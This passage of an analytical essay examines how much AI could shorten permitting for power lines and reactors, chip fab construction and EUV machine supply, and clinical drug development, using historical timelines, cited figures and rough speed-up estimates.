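Experience helps most here, and people gain it by building, but crews can apply lessons from one reactor to the next before the first is finished. China started nine CAP1000s in less than three years, so a team can install a module at one site and soon afterwards do it better at another. Spangler and colleagues project, in figures they call academic, that the next three pairs of American reactors could take 7, 6 and 5.5 years if the gaps between them are short.

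The comparison has serious gaps. American AP1000s have extra protection against aircraft impact that Chinese ones lack. Chinese labour is cheaper, more than 80% of a CAP1000 comes from Chinese suppliers, and a long list of committed orders lets those suppliers invest. Because these differences existed or changed together, nobody can say how many months each one saved. The 2011 Fukushima accident also led to new safety requirements that slowed China's first series, which makes the later improvement look slightly larger than it was. Above all, nobody can tell from construction dates what China's residents lost by having less say, or whether faster work has made any reactor less safe.

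### What legal time is for

Most of the legal steps give someone a chance to catch a mistake before it becomes permanent. People learn through public notice that a line may cross their land. During the comment period, they can point out a nest, a grave or a cheaper route that the developer has missed. Their right to sue gives the agency a reason to take their comments seriously. In a safety review, engineers who don't profit from approving a reactor check its design.

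This worked on the SunZia power line. Audubon, the bird conservation group, says the original river crossing posed a high risk of collisions for cranes, and objections led to a safer one. The Bureau also moved part of the route away from two homes. At Vogtle and its sister project, NRC inspectors found that a factory making modules had an inadequate system for checking quality. The repairs took time, but most people would want them made.

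The argument against the delays is that many came after the useful objections, or had little to do with them. American environmental law requires agencies to study harm but not to prevent it, so an agency can satisfy the law with a very long document that changes nothing. The Bureau received nine protest letters about SunZia's second review, found valid issues in three, and denied all three. In a 2024 study of appeals over environmental reviews, the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster building, found that agencies won about 80% of the time and that the cases ended roughly four years after the review. A project can lose its financing during that time, even if the agency eventually wins.

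The lawsuits may have been useful even if agencies won most of them, because fear of losing may have led agencies to do better reviews. But the threat of a suit also encourages agencies to study everything, including things nobody is worried about.

Much of the protection in SunZia's case came from talking to the right people, which could have happened years sooner. A biologist from Audubon credited Pattern with negotiating in good faith before it applied for the new route. New Mexico's public lands commissioner likewise told Axios (2025) that developers should meet affected communities early. Texas tried something similar on a larger scale when it planned lines to its windy regions, involving the public at the start in exchange for shorter reviews. Objectors in the cases that Ansolabehere and colleagues studied wanted recognition, a part in the process, a fairer share of the benefits and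 less damage to the land, none of which takes 15 years to provide.

### New rules since 2025

Two days after the appeals court revived the SunZia case, the US Supreme Court made such cases harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had found that a review of about 3,600 pages gave too little detail on oil drilling at one end of the railway and refining at the other. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how much to study.

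The decision should shorten reviews gradually, as agencies' lawyers become less afraid of leaving something out. It does not affect state permits, which delayed SunZia for years. It also interprets only the main environmental law, but the tribes in the San Pedro Valley rely heavily on a separate law that protects historic sites.

Congress had already set deadlines in 2023, allowing two years for a full environmental review and one year for a shorter one. SunZia's second review would have narrowly met the two-year limit, counting from the formal notice that opened it. In July 2025 Congress also let developers pay a fee to halve these deadlines. That December the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would give opponents 150 days to sue instead of six years and limit what courts can do if they win. The bill needed support from both parties in the Senate. Heinrich and another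 leading Democrat there broke off talks within days because the government had halted five offshore wind farms.

Their complaint shows that a deadline may not speed up a project that an agency does not want to approve. When an agency does want to approve a project, it can now act very fast. Emergency procedures that the Interior Department adopted in April 2025 allow about 28 days for a full review of many oil, gas, coal and uranium projects, but they exclude wind and solar power. The Miami Herald reports that the same administration has slowed permits for renewable energy, particularly wind. A government that can review a mine in a month could in principle review a wind farm as quickly, so delays of this kind are political choices that AI cannot remove.

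For reactors, an executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to decide on new applications within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The 18-month deadline looks achievable. In December 2025 the NRC completed its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application. That review covered permission to build, and TerraPower needs a separate licence to operate the reactor. Critics worry that a fixed deadline will push staff to approve designs they haven't fully understood. The deadline is safer if staff meet it by using better tools to do the same checks faster, rather than by doing fewer checks.

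### AI in the permit office

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is developing a set of such tools called PermitAI. It draws on a large collection of past environmental reviews to help officials find earlier work, draft new text and sort public comments. In February 2026 the laboratory and OpenAI published a test in which AI agents drafted sections of reviews, and estimated that the agents could cut drafting time by up to 15%. Models have improved a lot since then, so the reduction today is probably larger.

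During SunZia's second review, between the public comment periods, staff spent about ten months preparing the draft and six and a half months turning it into the final version. If they spent all that time drafting, a 15% saving would have been about two and a half months. If AI had done all of that work instantly, the review would have taken about 22 months instead of 38.

SunZia would have been slow even with very fast federal reviews. If the first review had taken one year instead of five, the second had taken six months, and everything else had taken as long as it did, the line would have opened about 11 years after the application instead of 18, a speed-up of 1.6. Some of the work in a review also has to wait for the right season, such as observing cranes when they arrive for the winter.

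AI could do more by shortening the bargaining. A developer could use it to compare thousands of routes in a day by cost, risk to birds and number of homes affected, and bring the best few to the first public meeting. Pattern's route ended two disputes because it was better for nearly everyone, but there won't always be such a route. In Arizona, more analysis would not have settled who should bear the harm, because one option ran through poor neighbourhoods of Tucson, another needed land that the Tohono O'odham Nation refused to open, and the last went through the San Pedro Valley.

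Nuclear licensing involves even more paperwork. Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2025 that it would use a Microsoft tool to draft the engineering and safety reports for license applications, with people checking the drafts. Faster drafting saves the applicant money, but it shortens the NRC's review only if the reports are also clearer or the NRC's staff have similar tools. A design complete enough to need a handful of amendments instead of 180 would help more.

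### When objecting becomes cheap

Opponents of a project can use AI too. In November 2025 *The Guardian* reported on Objector, a British service that for £45 reads a planning application, looks for grounds to oppose it and drafts the objection. Some planners and lawyers fear that cheap objections will swamp local officials. If each side's AI only produces more text for the other to read, permits could take longer than before.

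The risk that AI-written comments would slow permit reviews seems modest. The second review of the SunZia power line drew 186 submissions at the start, which staff divided into 835 comments, and 125 more submissions on the draft. AI could easily produce ten times as many, but it could also group them by the point they make, and the agency could answer each point once. The number of different good points would grow much more slowly than the number of submissions. Officials would still have to check plausible but false claims, such as an invented sighting of a rare bird.

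An increase in lawsuits would be harder to absorb, because judges' time is scarce and the parties can't automate it. The appeals court ruled on SunZia about 16 months after the tribes first sued, and decided only whether the case could go ahead. If cheaper legal research doubled the number of suits, waits for hearings would grow unless courts added judges or used AI for more of their preparation. But opponents still need to show that a project harms them, and they are less likely to win after the *Seven County* decision. A suit also doesn't stop construction unless a judge orders a halt. If a developer already has its permits and money, more lawsuits may increase its risk and interest rates rather than delay the project's opening.

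Maine's experience suggests that political opposition matters more than the cost of writing objections. The campaign against the power line grew out of residents' feeling that the company had ignored them, and established energy firms also opposed the line. The two sides together spent more than $100 million on the referendum. AI might help the next campaign organise faster and with less money.

AI might also lead towns to raise objections earlier, which would help both sides. The small Maine town of Caratunk wrote a letter supporting the line a few days after a short presentation that left out the exact route. Its leaders changed their minds as they learned more, and 25 towns along the route eventually withdrew their support or formally opposed the line. With an AI system to read the company's filings, Caratunk could have found its objections in the first week, when moving the line would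 still have been cheap.

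## How fast factories can be built

A factory occupies one site, so it needs fewer permits than a long power line, and its owner can choose a town that wants the jobs. Most of the delay comes from building the factory, equipping it and learning to run it. Chip factories (fabs), which AI depends on, are among the slowest to start producing.

### From groundbreaking to working chips

A fab prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, which are later cut into chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is building a group of fabs in Phoenix, Arizona. The table gives a timeline for the second fab. The dates come from TSMC (2022), GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024), GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). "Tools" are the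 machines that process the wafers.

| Step | Dates | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and steel frame | By December 2022 to February 2024 | More crews, night shifts |
| Rest of the structure | February 2024 to 2025 | More crews, experienced builders |
| Clean room, and waiting for tools | 2025 to late 2026 | Earlier orders, faster toolmakers |
| Installing tools, testing, raising output | Late 2026 to the second half of 2027 (planned) | More technicians, better-chosen test runs |

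The clean room has to keep out almost all dust. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the US, gives a limit of 10 or 100 particles of half a micron or more per cubic foot of air. According to Semiconductor Digest, a large fab can hold 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections for supplies such as power, gases and chemicals, which makes roughly 100,000 connections in total. Larger crews help because technicians can work on many connections at once. Software that finds two pipes in the same place before anyone installs them would also help.

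Engineers then have to raise the fab's yield, the share of its chips that work. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* says that a single run can take months. After each run, engineers look for the causes of defects, change the settings and run more wafers. Raising the yield has historically taken leading-edge fabs one to two years. If a run takes three months, engineers can fit four to eight runs in sequence into that time.

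AI could reduce the number of rounds by finding the causes of defects sooner and choosing better tests. Wafers also spend part of each run waiting for a free tool, and fabs already send urgent ones to the front of the queue. The engineer doubts that simulation could replace the runs altogether, since a change in step 50 can cause a defect in step 350 and some faults appear only at full volume.

That argument applies best to a new manufacturing process, because a company that copies a working fab has much less to learn. TSMC uses identical recipes and tools in several fabs and says this raises yields faster, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026). Its first Phoenix fab, which uses a process TSMC already ran in Taiwan, has yields comparable to those there, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*.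 Companies that only needed to make more of today's chips could therefore skip much of the one to two years.

The second fab's long schedule was also partly a business decision, and it evidently had some slack. TSMC first planned to start production in 2026, but a later schedule published by NIST, the US standards agency, gave 2028. In January 2026 TSMC moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

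### Arizona, Japan and Taiwan

Fabs take longer to build in some places than in others. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers about 635 new fabs from 1990 to 2020, which took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the Americas. These figures exclude the time spent on permits before construction.

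The average time to build a chip factory (fab) in the US rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. The number of new fabs in China rose from 14 to 95 over the same period, and the average build time there fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Practice may explain part of these changes, as it seems to for reactors, but the averages mix simple fabs with advanced ones, so they can't show how much.

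Getting from permitting and design to the first wafers takes 38 months for a chip factory (fab) in the US and 34 in Europe, compared with about 20 for one very large fab in Taiwan, according to figures from the fab builder Exyte reported in Semiconductor Digest. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American figure to slow permitting and to crews not building around the clock. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* adds that few American builders have the necessary experience, because the country had gone more than 20 years without building fabs on a large scale.

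TSMC's recent fabs differ in the same way. A company fact sheet on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, gives the start date for the first Phoenix fab, and SiliconANGLE's *TSMC begins mass-producing chips at newly opened fab in Japan* (2024) gives the production date for the Japanese one.

| Fab | Construction began | Volume production | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 |
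| Phoenix, first fab | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 43 |
| Phoenix, second fab | By December 2022 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | 55 to 60 |

The Kumamoto fab had a head start. The town had set aside the land in 2018 in case Sony, now a partner in the project, wanted to expand, according to the Taipei Times (2024). TSMC broke ground six months after announcing the fab, whereas land, infrastructure and consultation usually take about two years, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's 'Three' Speed Battle Secrets*. The builder rushed to hire 7,000 workers, offering above-average pay and ready-made housing. The crews worked in shifts around the clock, as TweakTown's *TSMC's new fab in Japan built in 2 years* reports.

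The crews finished the building in about 20 months. According to DIGITIMES, the local governor joked that almost all the cranes in Japan had come to help. A country can't concentrate its cranes like that on ten fabs at once.

After the building at Kumamoto was ready, TSMC needed another 12 months to reach mass production. If even larger crews had halved the construction time, production would have begun after 22 months instead of 32, or about 1.5 times as fast. Kumamoto makes older kinds of chips, so a leading-edge fab might need more time between finishing the building and reaching mass production.

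### The only maker of EUV machines

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only ASML makes them. Each one costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons, according to the Samsung engineer. VerWey notes that ASML ships each machine in 40 freight containers, using 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

The next table combines shipment figures from Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* with the plans ASML (2026) announced in July. From 2026 on, the table covers only the standard model.

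| Year | EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 |
| 2025 | 48 |
| 2026 | About 65 |
| 2027 | About 85 (planned) |
| 2028 | About 110 (possible) |

ASML expects to get much of this increase from its existing buildings. It is cutting the time to build and test a machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Because floor space is scarce, finishing each machine sooner could let the same space produce about 40% more machines a year if parts and workers kept up. ASML said in July that it needed no new clean rooms for its plans, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

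Even so, ASML's chief executive said in October that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). ASML began building a second large campus in September 2026.

At the peak of the Covid boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand, so it planned extra capacity that it could activate when needed, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. It is now using that capacity, and without those preparations its output would probably have risen more slowly. Further growth also depends on suppliers such as the German company Zeiss, whose precision optics take time to grind and test.

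The Samsung engineer concludes that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to at most about 18%, even with capable humanoid robots. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of about five. The essay calls this estimate a guess, and it looks too low. ASML plans to raise its output of EUV machines by about 30% a year, though it and its suppliers still rely mostly on human workers. New machines add to those already in use, so chip capacity won't necessarily grow as fast as ASML's output, but the industry can clearly expand faster than 18% a year when customers are willing to pay.

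The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML produce more than 200 machines a year within two years. ASML's current plans fall well short of that.

### Would chips hold back the rest of industry?

Damon Binder, a researcher with a physics doctorate whom Forethought interviewed for *How fast is post-AGI growth*, doubts that chips would be the main limit. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he uses data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. Electronics would make up 6.4% of that economy's output, up from 1.1% today, and data centres another 0.5%. Binder argues that chip production accounts for a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, and that the economy could make up for slow fab construction by building more fabs at once.

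Some readers of the post think doubling advanced chip production every year could be the hardest part. They doubt that any amount of money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and one suggests that chips might become the limit only after several doublings. As with permits, chips' small share of output is weak evidence that they won't cause delays.

The longer a fab takes to build, the more capacity companies must have under construction to sustain a given rate of growth. If capacity doubled every year and a fab took 43 months, like the first one in Phoenix, capacity would be about 12 times today's level by the time a fab started now was ready. Companies would therefore need to have about 11 times today's capacity under construction. They would need about five times if a fab took 32 months, as in Kumamoto, and about twice if it took 20 months.

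An economy that has been growing this fast for a while might manage it, because it would have many more builders and toolmakers. Today's economy hasn't started nearly enough fabs, and ASML would have to double its output every year too. Binder estimates the growth rate of an economy already arranged for fast growth, so chips could still hold back the first few years. Memory chips are already in short supply for data centres.

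The delay would also affect some industries more than others. Many machines can run on older chips, which fabs like Kumamoto's can make without EUV. AI needs advanced chips, although better algorithms could get more work out of each one.

### Shanghai and the Liberty ships

Other large factories can go up much faster. Binder's example of the best current practice is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which by Tesla's count took 168 working days, or about eight months. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars, to its own employees, at the end of December.

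The city gave Tesla land and quick permits, and Chinese banks lent much of the money. Tesla was also adapting a production line it already ran in California, and at first it imported many of the parts. Binder says most factories take one to two years to build, and thinks robot crews working day and night could cut that to three to six months. That may be realistic for a warehouse or a car plant, but the builders of a fab would still have to wait for tools and test wafers.

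American shipyards cut construction times even more during the Second World War. The first Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel, took 244 days from laying the keel to delivery in 1941. The average later fell to about 42 days. In November 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel. Workers had prepared huge sections in advance for this publicity stunt, and no yard repeated it.

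Eighteen yards produced more than 2,700 Liberty ships to essentially one design, so workers could repeat the same jobs hundreds of times. They welded large sections at the same time and then lifted them into place, so much of the work was done before the official construction time began. The government gave the yards priority for steel and replaced ordinary competitive bidding with contracts that covered the yards' costs. It also chose an old-fashioned steam engine because the navy needed the available turbines. This made the ships slow, but the yards didn't have to wait for turbines, the scarcest part.

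The labour needed to build each ship fell by about half, while construction time fell by more than four fifths. Most of the gain in speed must therefore have come from more people working at once and more work being done in advance, rather than from each worker getting more done. The economist Peter Thompson found in 2001 that investment in the yards accounted for much of the rise in productivity that earlier researchers had credited to experience.

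Thompson also found that shipyards achieved some of this productivity by letting quality fall. Many hulls cracked, especially in cold water, and a few ships broke in two. The cold made the steel brittle, and welded hulls lacked the riveted seams that might have stopped a crack from spreading. The lower quality was probably worth accepting in wartime, because submarines were sinking ships faster than the Allies could replace them. A fab owner has less reason to accept it, since a badly sealed pipe or a dirty room could ruin months of production.

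A long run of identical fabs could still bring some of the same gains, because crews who stay on one site and repeat much the same building should get faster. The third Phoenix fab broke ground in April 2025, and Chen reports that its tools should start arriving in September 2027, about 29 months later. The second fab took almost four years to reach that stage. Slack in the second fab's schedule exaggerates the improvement, although Focus Taiwan gave an even earlier date for the third fab's tools.

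### Productivity and robots on building sites

American construction as a whole has not benefited from that kind of practice. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson reported in 2023 that output per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, while productivity in the rest of the economy had grown strongly. Errors in measuring prices could explain some of the decline, but Goolsbee and Syverson also found no lasting improvement in the number of houses built per worker, a measure that doesn't depend on prices.

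Nobody has fully explained this record. Most buildings differ from the last one, many small firms share the work, and local rules vary, so builders repeat the same work less often than the wartime shipyards did. Computers have made drawing and scheduling much cheaper since 1970 without reversing the decline. This is a reason to expect only modest gains from further improvements in design and planning unless they also change how people build, for example by moving more of the work into factories.

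AI planning may bring some of those gains. ALICE Technologies, which sells AI software for scheduling construction, advertises that it cuts project time by 17% on average. If that held for an American fab, Exyte's 38 months would fall to about 32, still a year longer than its Taiwanese example. ALICE has an incentive to pick flattering cases, and a better plan saves time only if crews and materials arrive as scheduled.

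Robots on building sites mostly do one repetitive task each, such as printing floor plans onto concrete, drilling ceilings or placing solar panels. In late 2025 the American company Bedrock Robotics used self-driving excavators, supervised by people, to dig at a future factory site and load trucks with human drivers. Digging is a good early job for robots because it is repetitive and errors of a few inches rarely matter. But if earthworks take a tenth of a project's time, even instant digging would make the whole project only about 1.1 times as fast.

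The Samsung engineer expects humanoid robots to add little inside fabs, where machines already move the wafers and people mainly do repairs. Newcomers can train for entry-level technician jobs in 8 to 10 weeks, though a full qualification takes two years. Robots could help more while the fab is being built. If they could install pipes and cables as reliably as people, work at an American site could continue through the night, as it did at Kumamoto, without finding thousands of extra workers.

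## Taking a drug through clinical trials

Drug development takes a minimum amount of time that is physically hard to avoid. A company testing whether a pill prevents strokes has to wait until some of the people in its trial have had strokes. Hiring more staff doesn't shorten that wait, whereas a builder can often finish sooner by hiring a second crew. Biology accounts for only part of the delay in developing a drug, however.

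### From target to approval

A new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes what the target does, test versions of it in cells and animals, and choose one as the candidate. Phase I trials check its safety and dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II gives the first real evidence of whether it helps patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then applies for approval, in the US from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

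The trial and review times below are averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The first row gives the traditional time according to Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI. The second row gives the approximate time for one of the company's own drugs.

| Step | Typical time | Biology | Recruitment | Rules | Desk work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
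| Finding a candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | Cells and animals grow and respond | None | Few | Choosing the target, designing compounds |
| Animal safety tests | About 1 year | Animals take the drug for weeks or months | None | Required tests, then a 30-day wait | Reports, application |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | Volunteers absorb and clear each dose before a higher one | Dozens of people | Ethics approval | Choosing doses |
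| Phase II | 3.6 years | The disease responds or doesn't | Often 100 to 300 patients | Ethics approval | Trial design, analysis |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | Enough patients improve or get worse | Hundreds to thousands | Ethics approval, required follow-up | Choosing hospitals, analysis |
| Review | 1.3 years | None | None | Target of 6 or 10 months after a two-month check | Reading and checking the application |

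The last four rows add up to 10.5 years. More recent figures are similar. The time from Phase I to approval fell to 8.9 years in 2024 and rose to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), which cites the IQVIA Institute, a research group that tracks the drug industry.

Much of that time is spent waiting for patients to enrol or for the next trial to start. The median trial in 2025 took more than 16 months to enrol its patients, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). If each of three trials took that long, recruitment would take about four of the ten years. Gaps between trials, when companies raise money and plan the next one, took 17 months of a typical programme in the IQVIA Institute's 2025 report. They then grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Subtracting recruitment, the gaps and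 1.3 years of review leaves about three years for everything else, including setting up the trials and following the last patients. This division is rough because the figures come from different sets of trials and because the first patients start taking the drug while the company is still recruiting others.

AI is already speeding up the desk work. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) collects companies' own figures. One company reported cutting the time to draft a trial report from 180 hours to 80, and another reported choosing hospitals for a 14,000-patient heart trial in a two-hour meeting instead of four to six weeks. None of the companies ran a concurrent comparison group, and all had deployed or sold the tool they were reporting on. Even if the savings are real, they don't shorten the whole process much. Baser gives an industry baseline of 83 days from closing a trial's database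 to approving its report. Eliminating that time in all three phases would shorten a ten-year process by about eight months, a speed-up of 1.07 times.

### Waiting for enough events

Many Phase III trials end when a set number of events has occurred, such as deaths, relapses or heart attacks. A trial with 10,000 patients and three deaths says almost nothing about whether a drug saves lives. For a trial with two equal groups, statisticians estimate the number they need with Schoenfeld's formula:

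events = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events among patients on the drug divided by the rate among the others. If HR is 0.8, patients on the drug die at a 20% lower rate at any given time. The natural logarithm of HR, ln HR, gets closer to zero as the difference between the groups shrinks. z₁ depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm. At the usual 5% two-sided level, a drug with no effect would show a statistically significant difference, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time, and z₁ is 1.96. z₂ depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. For 90% power, z₂ is 1.28.

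With these values, the numerator is about 42, so a trial needs about 844 events if the drug's hazard ratio is 0.8 and about 88 if it is 0.5.

We can estimate how long a trial takes from the number of deaths it needs by assuming that untreated patients die at a steady rate of 10% a year, nobody drops out, and recruitment continues until enough deaths have occurred.

| Hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Time if 100 patients join each month | Time if 400 join each month |
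|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 844 | 50 months | 24 months |
| 0.7 | 331 | 32 months | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 88 | 17 months | 8 months |

A trial of the most effective drug in the table needs to record about a tenth as many deaths as a trial of the least effective, and finishes in about a third of the time. Recruiting patients four times as fast only halves the length of a trial, because patients who joined recently have had little time to get worse.

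AI could therefore shorten a trial by designing a drug that works much better. Cancer medicine offers some evidence that more effective drugs move through trials faster. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology*, which uses data from about ten years ago, found that drugs aimed at patients with a particular tumour type or mutation spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. Larger effects in well-chosen patients are probably part of the reason. But regulators may also have been more flexible about these drugs, and some of the drugs treat cancers that progress quickly.

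The need to detect side effects limits how small a trial can be. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, researchers can be about 95% sure that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000. With 300 patients, they can rule out only a rate above one in 100. A trial of a very effective drug might need only 88 events to prove its benefit but still need thousands of patients to check its safety. Some harms appear only after years of use.

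Other trials measure every patient at a fixed time instead of counting events. The wait then depends on how fast the disease changes, which is why two of the best-known drugs designed with the help of AI have had trials of quite different lengths.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the compound. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from target to drug candidate took about 18 months, and describes a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers. Insilico reports in *AI Meets IPF* that the first human tests came 30 months after the project started.

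In Phase IIa, a small, early form of Phase II, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. Both figures are very uncertain because a typical group had fewer than 20 patients. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* gives ranges of 10.9 to 185.9 for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo, so chance could account for much of the difference.

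Insilico then skipped the larger Phase IIb trial in China (Citeline, *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*). The Phase III trial will give 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). Insilico announced the first dose on September 9, 2026. AI cannot shorten the 52 weeks of treatment, so if recruitment takes a year, the last patient will finish around September 2028.

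Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. The biotech company Nimbus designed it with Schrödinger's software, which mainly uses physics to calculate how tightly a compound binds to its target, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends partly on the definition. Takeda, which now owns the drug, tested it in nearly 3,000 patients. In one trial, skin cleared completely by week 16 in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% of those on Sotyktu, an approved pill with the same target, according to *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026) by Stein Gold, who led the trial. The FDA plans to decide whether to approve zasocitinib by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

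Psoriasis suits fast trials because patients can see the result within weeks. Earlier research had also shown that blocking this target helps, whereas trials of rentosertib have to show that both the target and the compound work.

Other drugs have done worse. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes a Recursion drug that showed limited benefit, an Exscientia programme that stopped after a competitor's disappointing data, and layoffs of 30% at BenevolentAI after its lead drug failed. Counts across many companies give a fairer picture than individual cases:

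| | Drugs designed with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I success, to the end of 2023 | 80% to 90% | 40% to 65% historically |
| Phase II success, to the end of 2023 | About 40% | About 40% historically |
| Phase I success at small companies, most recent three years | 75% | Substantially lower without AI |
| Phase II success at small companies | Similar | Similar |
| Phase III success | Too few to judge | – |

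*Redefining drug discovery* reports that the Phase I figure for 2023 comes from 21 successes among 24 drugs. A sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 97%. Roland (2026) provides the figures for small companies in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* and also warns that the group is small.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation for the pattern. Phase I mostly tests the compound, and AI seems to be good at designing compounds that the body tolerates. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which AI has not predicted better than people have. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes a less flattering explanation to Bender and colleagues, that AI companies have mostly chosen well-studied targets, where safety problems are rarer. If so, some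 of the Phase I advantage would disappear as companies moved to less-studied targets.

Insilico says it now reaches a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, which saves about two years if we compare the midpoints of the two ranges. Using the times in the first table, that would cut a drug's total development time from almost 15 years to almost 13, making the process about 1.2 times as fast.

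### What fewer failures would change

A new drug costs roughly $2.6 billion, according to ProMarket, and most of that goes on trials and the failures within them. Higher success rates could therefore matter much more than a quicker start. Suppose that 100 drugs enter Phase I every year, 60% of those that reach Phase III succeed there, and regulators approve 90% of those that succeed.

| Phase I success | Phase II success | Phase III programmes a year | Approvals a year | Years from Phase I to approval |
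|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 85% | 40% | 34 | 18 | 10.5 |
| 85% | 80% | 68 | 37 | 10.5 |

The second row shows roughly what would happen if the record to 2023 held for the whole industry. In the third row, AI also learns to pick the right targets. Approvals more than triple, but patients still wait 10.5 years for any particular drug, including the first of the additional ones.

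The additional drugs also need patients. The third row has more than three times as many Phase III programmes as the first, and many of them would compete for the same hospitals and volunteers. If that slowed recruitment, each drug could take longer to test. Stronger drugs that need fewer events would ease the problem, as would dropping weak drugs before they reach patients.

### Shorter trials and their risks

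Companies can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size instead of survival. The FDA has accepted such surrogate endpoints since 1992 through accelerated approval, usually on condition that the company confirms the benefit later. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs on this route finish clinical development about three years sooner.

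Rentosertib's trial similarly measures lung capacity rather than deaths. Suppose it counted deaths instead, half of untreated patients died within three years, and the drug halved the death rate. About 50 of the 320 patients would then die in the year, short of the 88 deaths needed, so the trial would have to be much larger or longer.

A drug can improve a marker without helping patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. AI may find better markers by searching years of patient records, but a marker that predicts death in untreated patients can fail to predict it once a drug acts on the marker directly.

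An adaptive trial lets researchers check the results partway through and change the trial according to rules set in advance. They might drop a dose that isn't working, stop early, or go straight from Phase II to Phase III at the same hospitals, which would remove one of the gaps between trials. However, each extra look at the results makes a false positive more likely. Five evenly spaced looks at a useless drug, each with the usual 5% threshold, would produce a false positive about 14% of the time. Statisticians correct for this by setting a stricter threshold at each look. Trials that stop early still tend to exaggerate the benefit, because they often stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is. They also collect less information about safety.

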